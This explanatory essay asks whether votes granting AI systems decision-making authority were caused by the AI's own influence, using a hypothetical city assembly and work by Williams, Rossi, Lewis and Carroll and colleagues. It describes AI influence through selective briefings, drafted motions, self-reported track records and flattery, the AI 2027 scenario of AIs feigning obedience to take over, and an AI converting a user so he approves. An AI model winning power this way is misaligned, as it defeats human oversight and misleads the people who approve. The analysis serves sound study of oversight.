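# Testing whether approvals of AI authority were caused by the AI's own influence

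## How an AI system can influence the people who decide on its powers

Any organisation that uses an AI system must decide how much the system may do without a person confirming it first. A hospital can let software suggest a drug dose for a doctor to confirm, or let the software set the dose itself. In the second case, the system holds AI authority, meaning a standing power to make decisions that take effect without a human approving each one. People grant or extend that authority through an approval, such as a vote, a signature or a board decision. The people who take part in giving an approval are the approvers.

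People who decide on an AI system's powers need information, and some of it may come from the system itself. If they approve, they may have judged the system soundly, or they may have approved only because of what it told them. Whether they would have approved without that influence is a causal question. Evidence can help answer it, but good evidence is harder to get than it first appears.

### Trusting an AI system and letting it decide

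*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes between handing over trust to an AI and handing over decisions, though people can do both. In a trust handoff, people depend on an AI not to act against them, because it could do them serious harm if it did. In a decision handoff, the AI makes decisions alone, or effectively alone because the human who must sign accepts whatever it recommends. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program has handed over trust, since the AI could hide a security flaw that the programmer would miss. Accepting all of the AI's design suggestions with a keypress, except the plainly insane ones, hands over decisions.

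For the larger cases, Kokotajlo uses the analogy of a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. Decision handoff is therefore broader than AI authority, because it includes arrangements in which a human still signs everything but the signature no longer affects what is decided.

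Trust does not oblige anyone to hand over decisions. A nonprofit board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or defy it, and still reject the candidate for wanting to take the organisation in a direction the board does not want. It is harder to hand over decisions without trust. A hospital that lets an AI run much of a patient's care, on evidence that the AI is more competent than the staff, also gives it the means to kill the patient.

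One reader objected that trust handoff is hard to define. All of a company's employees could decide tomorrow to wreck the company, the reader argued, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed trust to them. Kokotajlo conceded that both kinds of handoff are hard to measure, and treats them as matters of degree. A formal approval is easier to study because it has a date, a text and a list of the people who approved it.

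People disagree about whether to give such approvals at all. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The essay's conditions for this include a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company, and strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims.

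In November 2026, AI companies disagreed publicly about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some people inside Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once the cars are statistically shown to be safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any handover of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to keep their agency over the future. Anthropic answered that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the account of his views absurd and distinguished an AI that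 governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that opponents of handover have no better plan, and sees not building superintelligent AI as the only tolerable alternative.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and acts of government is clear in extreme cases but less clear in between. Moving money between hospital accounts is a task, but it is also a small act of government when it involves deciding which ward goes short.

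### The routes of influence

Conversation is the most obvious route. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo draws on, a system named Safer-4 nominally answers to a human Oversight Committee. It negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever members objected in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. The explanations could all have been true. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes deception from persuasion and from relationship-seeking, which works through attachment. The strength of the effect remains uncertain. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that the laboratory results apply outside the lab.

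An AI system can also influence decision-makers without making an argument, just by choosing what to include in briefings and summaries. A briefing on automated payments, for example, might give the average time saved and leave out the few payments that went badly wrong. Each sentence would be true, and a reader who never saw the underlying accounts would have no way to notice the omission. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's analyses.

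An AI can also influence the decision by drafting the proposal. Suppose a committee member would most like to let an AI make payments up to a fixed cap, would accept payments with no cap, and would least like to give it no power. If the AI drafts a motion with no cap and the only alternative is to reject it, the member will sincerely vote yes. The AI has obtained a vote for uncapped payments without changing the member's mind, so an inquiry that looked only for changed opinions would miss this influence.

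An AI may also supply the reports on its own performance, such as error rates, logs and explanations of what went wrong. Bentham's Bulldog relies on a version of this in an essay, which says people can find out whether the values an AI has reached are objectively right, or merely ones it endorses, by asking the AI once they have some assurance that it is good at philosophy. This method depends on that assurance, which has to come from somewhere other than the AI's own account. Having a different AI do the checking may not be enough, since earlier research has found that language models acting as judges tend to favour AI-generated text.

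The last route is the system's track record, which is awkward because good performance ought to persuade people. A member who votes to extend an AI's powers because it has made few mistakes is responding to evidence, as they should under the argument from self-driving cars. But the AI produced that evidence, and somebody chose which tasks would count. A record built on small, supervised decisions may be poor evidence of how the AI would handle large, unsupervised ones. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs behave obediently for months as part of a plan to take over, so their good record is a means of gaining power. A track record can also disable other checks, as it did when Safer-4's committee stopped objecting because its objections had never succeeded.

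### Influence without intent

An AI system can influence people by any of these routes without scheming. Its training can leave it with a bias that sways the people who read its output, and there is direct evidence of a bias in favour of AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran three experiments that gave the same tasks to 11 language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

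Trabelsi and colleagues began with open requests for advice. The models answered 100 prompts about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, each time with a ranked list of five recommendations. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did, with an average position of 1.23. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups, but in only 41% of those about investment. There is no correct rate to compare these figures with, and AI may well have been good advice. The prompts also asked for the current "top" or "best" options, and this wording makes models recommend AI more often. The researchers therefore describe the result as prominence and use the word "bias" only for the experiments that had a benchmark.

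The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with actual salaries. The researchers took 2,004 salary records from the US Department of Labor, half of them for AI jobs, and matched the two halves on year, occupation, state, industry, full-time status and wage level. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The researchers then swapped only the job titles in 495 matched pairs. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. The AI jobs in those pairs actually paid 2.7% more, so the title inflated the predictions by about 7% beyond the actual pay difference (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

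A general tendency to favour high technology might explain that, so the third experiment compared AI with closely related fields. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university and college programmes had awarded in a year, using 304 records of AI programmes and 304 of related computing programmes such as computer science and cybersecurity. Relative to the true counts, the estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for the related programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). In both benchmarked experiments, the difference was in the same direction for all 11 models.

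The models had nothing to gain from this. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest more ordinary causes, such as training text that links AI with growth and promise, and tuning that rewards ambitious, agreeable answers. They did not test whether anyone acted on the inflated figures, and estimating a salary is quite different from recommending that an AI be given more power.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, came closer to that question by studying how models choose between a person and an algorithm for a job. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how far they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions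 from each side, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one side. One side had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the more accurate side in half the trials and the human in the other half, so a model that always bet on the more accurate side would have chosen each equally often. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was predicting student performance. Their preference for the algorithm was weakest on heart disease, where they chose it in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%.

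That split between rating and betting has not lasted. Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with six newer models. When the models rated trust without seeing a track record, they favoured the algorithm more than the older models had. The average difference in trust was close to zero, and they rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. When they were shown the track records, they bet far more accurately than the older models. Their bets still leaned towards the algorithm, but the lean fell just short of statistical significance.

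For approvals, the instability of a model's tilt matters as much as its direction. A model's answer about whether it trusts machines is a poor guide to how it will advise on delegating to one, and an answer from last year's version may not hold for this year's. When 100 people misjudge a question independently, many of their mistakes cancel out, but if they all read briefings from one system, they can all be wrong in the same direction. A large majority is then weaker evidence than it appears.

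### A city assembly votes

In a hypothetical case, a city assembly of 100 members votes on a motion to let an AI system move money between the city's hospital funds without human sign-off. The same system has written the members' briefings for the past six months. The motion needs 51 votes to pass and gets 62.

This is a decision handoff, because transfers will take effect without a person approving each one. It is also a trust handoff, because the system could now leave a hospital without money before anyone noticed. The count of 62 has more than one possible explanation. The system may be very good at the work, and the briefings may have reported this accurately. Or the briefings may have made an ordinary system look excellent, whether or not the system had anything that could be called intent. Some members may have made up their minds before the first briefing. Which explanation is true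 matters most under the philosopher Bernard Williams's critical theory principle, which holds that accepting a justification of power does not count if that power produced the acceptance.

Four tests could help tell these histories apart. A comparison test checks whether similar people whom the AI did not influence would also approve. A tracking test uses the members' recorded views over the six months to find when those views changed and what preceded each change. A removal test checks whether the approval survives when the AI's arguments are taken out of the case for the motion. A disclosure test checks whether the members stand by their approval after learning how it came about.

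## When influence by the party seeking power cancels an approval

Williams states the critical theory principle in one sentence of "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", the essay that opens his *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification carries no weight if it was "produced by" the same coercive power that the justification is meant to defend. Writing about states, Williams argues that one group of people terrorising another is not yet politics. A state also claims that the people it coerces would be wrong to fight back, and so it owes them a justification. Its own strength cannot be the justification, because might does not make right. Their acceptance is not enough either, since a government can drill people into accepting its rule.

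Williams calls the principle sound but warns that it is hard to decide what "produced by" should mean. Some cases are easy, such as a racial hierarchy whose victims have come to accept the story used to keep them at the bottom. A harder case is a government whose citizens approve of it because it builds good hospitals. Its power caused their approval, since it raised the taxes and hired the doctors, but hardly anyone would disregard their approval for that reason. "Produced by" must therefore mean something narrower than "caused by", but the essay does not define that narrower meaning.

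*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) quotes a narrower version from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. Williams imagines someone who learns that they accept a moral claim solely because of another's power, and concludes that this person has no reason to go on accepting it. In the city assembly that votes on automated hospital payments, a member who read the AI system's briefings and also went through the hospital accounts would have a reason of their own, so this version would not apply to them.

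### The argument in premises

Applied to an AI system, the argument runs as follows:

1. The approval is what justifies the AI's power to decide.
2. Nothing that a power has produced can justify that power.
3. The AI's power produced the approval.
4. So the approval does not justify the AI's power.

Its appeal comes from a circle that Williams describes in *Truth and Truthfulness*. People believe their society is just because their instructors taught them so, and they accept the instructors' authority because it comes from a society they believe is just. Neither belief has any support besides the other. Aytac compares this to epistemic circularity, in which someone relies on a source to conclude that the source is reliable. An assembly member who trusts the payments system only because of the system's own briefings reasons the same way.

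The argument works only if "produced" means the same thing throughout. If it means "caused", the third premise may be easy to prove, but the second is false, as the example of the government with the good hospitals shows. If it means something narrower, such as "indoctrinated" or "deceived", the second premise is plausible, but proving the third requires showing that the briefings changed people's votes in that objectionable way, not just that they changed them.

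### Judges in their own affairs

In *Critical Responsiveness*, Rossi (2024) thinks that Williams's principle rests on the moral ideal of freedom from others' power, and tries to base it on a claim about evidence instead. On this version, the powerful should not shape the beliefs that support their power, because that makes them judges in their own affairs, and such judges are unreliable. "Father knows best" is not a reliable belief if a patriarchal family instilled it. Rossi also imagines a journal editor who knowingly uses a referee report written by the paper's own author. The editor would be reckless to rely on it, even though the author may know the paper's faults better than anyone, because people who referee their own work tend not to judge it reliably.

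Rossi concludes only that a belief with such a history is suspect, whether or not it is true, and that learning its history gives people a reason to withdraw support from the institution, though other reasons can outweigh it. The history implies nothing directly about the institution itself. Supposing that it does is the genetic fallacy, which treats a belief's bad origin as proof that no good argument for it exists. Even if all 62 members who voted yes relied on the system's briefings, the system may still be the best way to pay the hospitals. The assembly can get a second opinion, just as the editor can send the paper to another referee.

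In Rossi's human examples, powerful people mislead others, deliberately or not, because they are inclined to keep their power. Rossi's later paper, *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?* (2025), mentions motivated reasoning as one of the causes. An AI system may have no such inclination. The models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated AI salaries though they had nothing to gain, while the older models in Bo and colleagues' study rated human experts above algorithms. Each system therefore has to be tested for bias about its own merits. The company that sells the system has a more familiar stake, and Rossi's suspicion applies to the company unchanged. Rossi leaves open how unreliable a source has to be before beliefs that rest on it stop counting.

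### Acceptance without domination

Aytac agrees that circular beliefs are badly formed but denies that they always involve domination, which is what Williams wanted the principle to detect. In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders. The insiders come to identify with the ruler and accept the ruler's claim to power only for that reason. Their acceptance fails Williams's test because the ruler's power produced it, but the ruler used that power on the outsiders. Aytac draws the same distinction with a police officer who arrests an aggressor. Another citizen hears of the arrest, starts going out later at night and grows careless about other dangers. The officer's power has influenced this citizen and made their beliefs less accurate without coercing them.

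Aytac therefore revises the principle so that acceptance doesn't count if the power in question is its only source and the power-holder exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is being assessed. Indoctrination in compulsory schools meets both conditions. So does manipulation by a state that censors the press, because the state has information that it keeps from its subjects. The insiders' bias does not meet both, partly because the ruler may be as deluded as they are.

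Something similar could happen in the city if, during a trial period, the system kept most hospitals well funded by underfunding one district's hospital. Members from the other districts might grow fond of the system and vote for it. Nobody would have dominated them, so their acceptance stands under Aytac's revised principle. Their votes would still be poor evidence that the system is fit to run the payments, so Rossi's version survives the objection. But if the worry is about how people are treated, the underfunded district has the complaint, and an inquiry into how the other members formed their beliefs could miss it.

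### Whether power can legitimate itself

In *Can power be self‐legitimating?*, Cozzaglio and Greene (2019) question whether Williams is entitled to use the principle. Williams belongs to the school of political realism, which holds that politics has its own standards, not derived from morality. Rossi's essay sets out three defences that Cozzaglio and Greene consider on Williams's behalf. Williams could say that it is wrong to use power to influence people's values, but that is a moral claim. He could say that self-produced acceptance is incompatible with a genuinely political relationship, but that assumes what he needs to prove. Or he could say that a state which produces its own acceptance has failed to establish political order, but Cozzaglio and Greene think this would be very hard to show.

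Cozzaglio and Greene prefer the sociologist Max Weber's view that rule is legitimate when its subjects see it as matching their values. Weber expected rulers to help create that belief. Cozzaglio and Greene argue that rulers can still be criticized on this view, because they must uphold the values they appeal to. An AI system that won its authority by promising to share money fairly between hospitals would lose its claim to legitimacy once it stopped doing so, regardless of how the assembly came to believe the promise.

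This is a real constraint, but it depends on people being able to see whether the ruler keeps to those values. If the system that moves the money also reports where it went, the assembly may keep seeing fairness where there is none. Rossi argues more generally that people cannot tell whether they live under a political order or disguised domination unless they understand their society well enough, and that power distorts this understanding when it generates its own support.

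### An adviser that coerces no one

Williams was writing about police, courts and armies. An AI system that writes briefings cannot arrest anyone, and members can throw its briefings away unread.

Rossi would extend the principle to influence without coercion. In a footnote, he applies it to political power that is not coercive, and warns that a focus on coercion could mislead. His analogy supports this, since an author who referees their own paper coerces nobody. If the fault lies in relying on an interested judge, it remains whether or not the judge coerces anyone. And although the adviser coerces no one before the vote, its later decisions will bind people who never read a briefing, such as the patients of a hospital that loses its funds.

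On the other side, the demand for justification in Williams's essay begins when someone uses force and calls resistance wrong, and an adviser does neither. Also, when the assembly first votes, the system has no power to move money, so that power cannot have produced the approval. The system influenced the members through the access the city had given it as an adviser. The approval is fully circular only at a later vote, when a system that already controls payments has used them to win support for wider powers. The principle in its original form therefore fits extensions of AI authority better than first grants.

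An adviser can come closer to coercion if people can hear from nobody else. Aytac notes that Williams allowed for a broad sense of coercion that includes preventing people from hearing of other options. An AI that wrote all of an assembly's briefings and filtered every outside report would fit that description. But an assembly is not coerced in this sense just because it has never hired an auditor, since it still could.

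Rossi's version thus applies to advisers more easily than Williams's. But it supports a weaker complaint, that the approval is poor evidence, and leaves open whether anyone wronged the approvers.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

One way to identify objectionable influence is by how it works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as a process with transparent goals that offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

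In one version of the city's briefings, the system tells members that a payment used to take nine days and took two during the trial, and it attaches the ledger. The claim is true and members can check it. A member who votes yes because of it has been rationally persuaded, even if they would otherwise have voted no and the AI gained power as a result. But if the ledger runs to 4,000 pages and nobody on the staff can read it, members have to take the system's word for the claim.

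In another version, the briefing gives the same true averages but leaves out three large payments that went to the wrong hospital. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether an omission can misrepresent and whether this one was deliberate. An omission caused by a bias left over from training may not be deliberate in any useful sense, but it misleads members just as much.

Akbulut and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to classify selective information. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had instructed to push one side. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the researchers were measuring the model's effect against a selective briefing. In one condition, the model had a hidden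 goal and orders not to invent facts or deceive. That condition also resembled the city's selective briefing, but the researchers used it to test manipulation. Selection matters because the research they review suggests that AI persuades largely by supplying facts, and an AI can choose which facts to supply.

In the last version, the system tells each member that they ask the sharpest questions in the assembly. This gives them no reason to think the system handles payments well. If it wins their votes by making them like it, it has exploited a bias and bypassed their reasoning. Flattery is the clearest case of manipulation here, but it may do no harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so flattering an assembly into adopting a good payments system might be lawful. The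 test of an approval, however, is whether the members authorised the system, and a good result doesn't show that they did.

Researchers disagree about where the line falls, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. It describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That wording puts more weight on what the person knows than Akbulut and colleagues' definition does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) draws hardly any line at all. It mentions unfair and non-transparent methods as especially relevant, but treats any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". All six models in its test of reversing attitudes succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the score does not show how often they did so with a good argument. Applied to the city, the definitions give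 different results:

| Briefing | Akbulut and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and checkable argument | Rational persuasion | Rational persuasion | Counts if opinion shifts enough |
| True but selective briefing | Manipulation if it misrepresents on purpose | Manipulation if it serves a goal the reader does not fully understand | Counts if opinion shifts enough |
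| Flattery | Manipulation, because it exploits a bias | Manipulation unless the member sees what it is for | Counts if opinion shifts enough |

Even clear manipulation may not explain the vote. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model behaved manipulatively did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or actions. Finding frequent flattery in a system's logs would therefore not be enough to show that flattery won the vote, though it would show that the system had treated members badly, which Akbulut and colleagues consider a harm in itself.

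### Candidates and companies persuade people too

People who want power also persuade those who can give it to them. A candidate for mayor makes speeches, and a software company pitches its product to a hospital board. Many voters would not have backed the mayor without the campaign, but nobody annuls the election for that reason. It therefore seems unfair to annul an approval because an AI made the case for itself.

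This parity objection succeeds against any rule that cancels an approval merely because the beneficiary influenced it, since such a rule would cancel most elections. The available evidence also does not show that AI is so much more persuasive than people that it needs a rule of its own. In a table of experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-written messages on policy issues moved opinion by 9 percentage points and human-written ones by 8. AI-written propaganda moved it by 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real human propaganda. In a trivia experiment, the figures were 17 points for AI and 9 for people. Akbulut and colleagues cite newer work in which AI outperformed paid human persuaders and political consultants. But an unusually gifted speaker can also win an election fairly, so persuasive strength alone does not determine which approvals should be cancelled.

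The surrounding conditions matter more. In a fair election, voters know that the candidate wants their votes, rivals can answer back, and the winner has to face the voters again. Without these conditions, human mandates look weak as well. Few people would respect the victory of a mayor who owned the only newspaper in the city. The payments system is in some ways more like that mayor than an ordinary candidate, because members may read its briefings as neutral staff work and fail to discount them as they would a sales pitch. One experiment in the same table gives this worry some support. People wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions, and their views shifted by 13 points. Fewer than 30% noticed the slant.

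A better human comparison might be a finance director who writes the board paper on whether to raise their own spending limit. A careful board would ask someone else to write it, or at least insist on a declaration of interest. Treating the AI the same way is consistent with parity, which requires the same standard for people and AI systems but does not guarantee that human mandates will pass. Rossi would go further and accept that many human mandates are suspect too, since his argument casts doubt on a wide range of hierarchies, from states to families.

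### Why a causal finding is not enough

Suppose an inquiry establishes that 15 of the 62 members who voted yes would have voted no without the system's briefings. Without the briefings, the motion would have received 47 votes, four short of the 51 it needed, so the approval depended on the AI's influence. This could be true of all three versions of the briefings, so the number of changed votes cannot determine whether there is a case for holding the vote again. If the 15 members read an accurate comparison and checked it against the ledger, they did what assemblies expect of their members. If they read a briefing that hid the misdirected payments, or were won over by flattery, there is a case for a new vote.

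Showing that an AI's influence caused an approval is therefore never enough to void it. That also requires a normative premise about what kind of influence an approval must be free of. Rossi objects to relying on a judge with an interest in the verdict. Aytac objects to power exercised over the people whose acceptance is in question. Someone who starts from the definitions of manipulation would object to influence that bypasses people's reasoning.

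Williams needed such a premise too. Prinz and Rossi (2017), in *Political realism as ideology critique*, point out that Williams calls a state unjust if it fails his test, which brings a moral judgement into a theory that was meant to start from politics. Rossi hopes to avoid moral premises by relying only on standards of good evidence. Sleat (2025), in *Against realist ideology critique*, argues that the attempt to leave morality out is misguided. Whichever of them is right, a standard of good evidence specifies what people ought to rely on, and no experiment on how they voted can establish that.

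The choice of premise also determines what an inquiry should look for once it has found that the system's influence caused the approval. On Rossi's view, it should ask whether members had a source that did not depend on the system; on Aytac's, whether the system or its owner had power over them. If the concern is manipulation, the inquiry has to compare the briefings with what the system's records contained. Even a serious fault may only give members a reason to reconsider. Whether the vote loses its legal force depends on the assembly's rules for setting a decision aside.

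## What it means for an approval to depend on the AI's influence

In the example of the 15 changed votes, the city assembly would not have approved automated hospital payments but for the AI system's briefings. Lawyers call this relation but-for dependence. An approval is influence-dependent when both of these are true:

1. The approvers gave the approval.
2. They would not have given it in the baseline, which is a specified situation without the AI's influence.

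In the baseline, uninfluenced deliberators consider the motion. They may be real, such as residents who never saw a briefing, or imaginary, such as the same assembly members as they would have been if the briefings had never gone out. The assembly voted only once, after reading the briefings, so no document records what it would have done without them.

### Taking away the influence and nothing else

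In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on but-for dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he held that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Two of the conditions he attached to this affect how an inquiry into an approval should proceed.

The AI's influence can cause the approval only if the two are distinct events. Nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", but saying it doesn't cause saying it loudly, because these are not separate events. A similar problem arises if the AI drafted the motion and "the approval" means the adoption of that exact text, because the approval then depends on the AI automatically. It makes more sense to describe the approval by the powers it grants. If a clerk would otherwise have drafted a motion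 granting the same powers, and the assembly would have passed it, the approval did not depend on the AI's drafting.

Everything before the imagined change also has to stay as it was. Suppose an enthusiastic mayor both ordered the briefings and lobbied members over dinner. The right comparison keeps the mayor's enthusiasm and the dinners, and removes only the briefings. Lewis rules out backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that without the briefings the mayor must have been less enthusiastic, so there would have been no dinners and the members would have voted no. That reasoning attributes the effect of the dinners to the briefings. Comparing the city with another that never bought an AI system can lead to the same mistake, since the two cities may have differed from the start.

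### When more than one cause would have been enough

Suppose one member opposed the motion at first, then read the briefings and, in the same week, heard a trusted colleague argue for it. The member voted yes, and either influence alone would have been enough. The but-for test identifies neither as a cause, because removing just one would not have changed the vote, although the member would have voted no if both had been absent. Such an approval is overdetermined, meaning that it has two or more causes, each sufficient alone. Philosophers usually illustrate the pattern with a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them.

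The result is less odd for an approval than for a murder. Someone who asks about dependence wants to know whether the approval would stand without the AI, and this member's would. The member also had a source other than the system, as Rossi's objection to judges in their own affairs requires. But if the colleague formed that opinion by reading the same briefings, removing the AI's influence removes both causes, and the vote was influence-dependent. An inquiry therefore has to trace influence through other people, and a member who sincerely names a colleague as the source may not know where the colleague got the opinion.

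A backup cause creates a different difficulty. Suppose a rival company's AI system is due to present the case for automation on Friday to any member who is still undecided. The briefings persuade a member on Tuesday, so the company cancels the presentation. If the briefings had failed, the presentation would have persuaded the member instead. The vote fails the but-for test again, even though the first system clearly persuaded the member.

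In a standard philosophical example of a backup cause, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire only because he sees the first shoot. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's decision to shoot, since the second would have shot instead. Lewis handles this by breaking the history into steps. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Lewis counts any such chain of dependence as causation. The same reasoning works for the member. By Wednesday nobody was going to present anything, so the vote depended on the conviction the member held that day, and the conviction depended on Tuesday's briefing. The reasoning fails for the member with the trusted colleague, because both influences continued all the way to the vote, and at no point did the vote depend on one of them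 alone.

Lewis's chain shows which system persuaded the member, but not whether the approval needed an AI's persuasion at all. To find that out, an inquiry has to consider how the member would have voted without either system. The member would have voted no, so the approval depends on AI influence, though not on either system alone. If inquiries removed only one system at a time, a company could protect any approval by having a second system ready to persuade the member if the first didn't. The same problem arises when an AI has given several arguments that would each have been enough, and the test removes only one at a time.

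### From one member's vote to the assembly's decision

Some votes can depend on the AI without the decision depending on it. Let *u* be the number of members who voted yes only because of the briefings, and *d* the number whom the briefings put off and who would otherwise have voted yes. Then:

votes in the baseline = 62 − *u* + *d*

The motion needs 51 votes, so the approval depends on the briefings only if *u* − *d* is at least 12. If the briefings swayed 11 members towards the motion and none against it, it would have passed without them, with 51 votes. All 11 could truthfully report that the AI had changed their vote, and the approval would still not be influence-dependent. If the briefings won 20 votes and lost five, the baseline total is 47, the same as if they had won 15 and lost none, so counting only the votes won would exaggerate the briefings' effect.

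The opposite mistake is to test the members one by one. With 15 swayed members, removing the influence on any one of them leaves 61 votes, so no single conversion changed the outcome. The UK Supreme Court considered this pattern in *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a case about whether insurance policies covered businesses' losses from the COVID-19 pandemic. *The law of causation* recounts that the judges cited an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it. No one person's push was necessary, so a but-for test applied person by person would find nobody responsible. The court concluded that an event can count as a cause in combination with many others even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. The test for the assembly must likewise remove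 the influence on all the members at once.

The voting rule also matters. If a board of five must be unanimous, one swayed director makes the approval dependent. Members can also pass the influence on to each other. If the briefings convert one member, who then wins over three others in debate, those three belong in *u* even if they never opened a briefing.

So far we have assumed a definite fact about how each member would have voted, but real people may have had only some chance of voting yes. Lewis allows for this with the example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that makes an explosion more likely. If someone turns up the dial and the bomb goes off, their act was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. Lewis counts an event as dependent on a cause if the event's chance would have been much lower without it.

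Small chances for members can add up to a large chance for the motion. Suppose 47 members were certain to vote yes, and each of the 15 others would have had the same independent chance of doing so without the briefings. The motion needs four of them:

| Each of the 15 members' chance of voting yes without the briefings | Chance that the motion passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% |

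An investigator who is slightly wrong about each member can therefore be badly wrong about the result. The result also depends on whether the members vote independently. If the 15 always vote as a bloc and each has a 30% chance of voting for the motion, it has a 30% chance of passing.

### How an AI can change the person who judges it

Removing the AI's influence requires some idea of how people would have thought and felt without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define this precisely. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an AI that acts step by step. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the AI, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI tries to maximize its expected total reward.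 When the reward function represents what a person wants, the model assumes that those wants never change.

Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. In their dynamic-reward model, the person has a "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can score well in one state and badly in another. An action can change the world, the person's cognitive state, or both.

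They define influence in three steps:

1. Assume an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step.
2. Work out how θ would develop under that policy. It may well change, because people change their minds without help from an AI. The probabilities of the different paths that θ could take are the person's natural reward evolution.
3. Work out the same probabilities under the policy that the AI actually follows. If they differ in any way from the natural ones, the policy influences the person.

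In symbols, a policy π influences the person if P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction). This definition is neutral, so it covers the influence of a good teacher as well as that of a swindler. It also means that a change of mind is not in itself a sign of influence. If members would have grown tired of signing off payments anyway, the briefings they received during that time may not have influenced them.

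An AI can change θ without changing the vote, as when its briefings make a firm supporter even keener. An approval can also depend on the AI's influence when θ stays the same. The committee member who wanted a cap voted for the AI's uncapped draft because the AI had altered the options, which belong to the state of the world rather than to θ. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the AI did not influence that member, so an inquiry into approvals also needs the but-for test.

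### Bob, Diana and the self that judges

The model's main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If it shows him the content, Bob is in the "influenced" state at the next step. If it does nothing, he is in the "natural" state. Natural Bob gives the AI 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for showing the content. Influenced Bob gives it −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing the content. Each version applies its scores to every step, including those when Bob is in the other state. Over three steps, starting with natural Bob, the totals are:

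| The AI's policy | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total | Total when Bob scores each step as he is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the content | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show the content | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to show him the content, even if he has stopped being one. No policy is best for both, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous. The last column shows why this is dangerous. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment accepts one score of −100 to convert him, then collects 100 at every later step. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, so conversion scores higher only from the third step on. Once converted, Bob sincerely approves of what the AI does.

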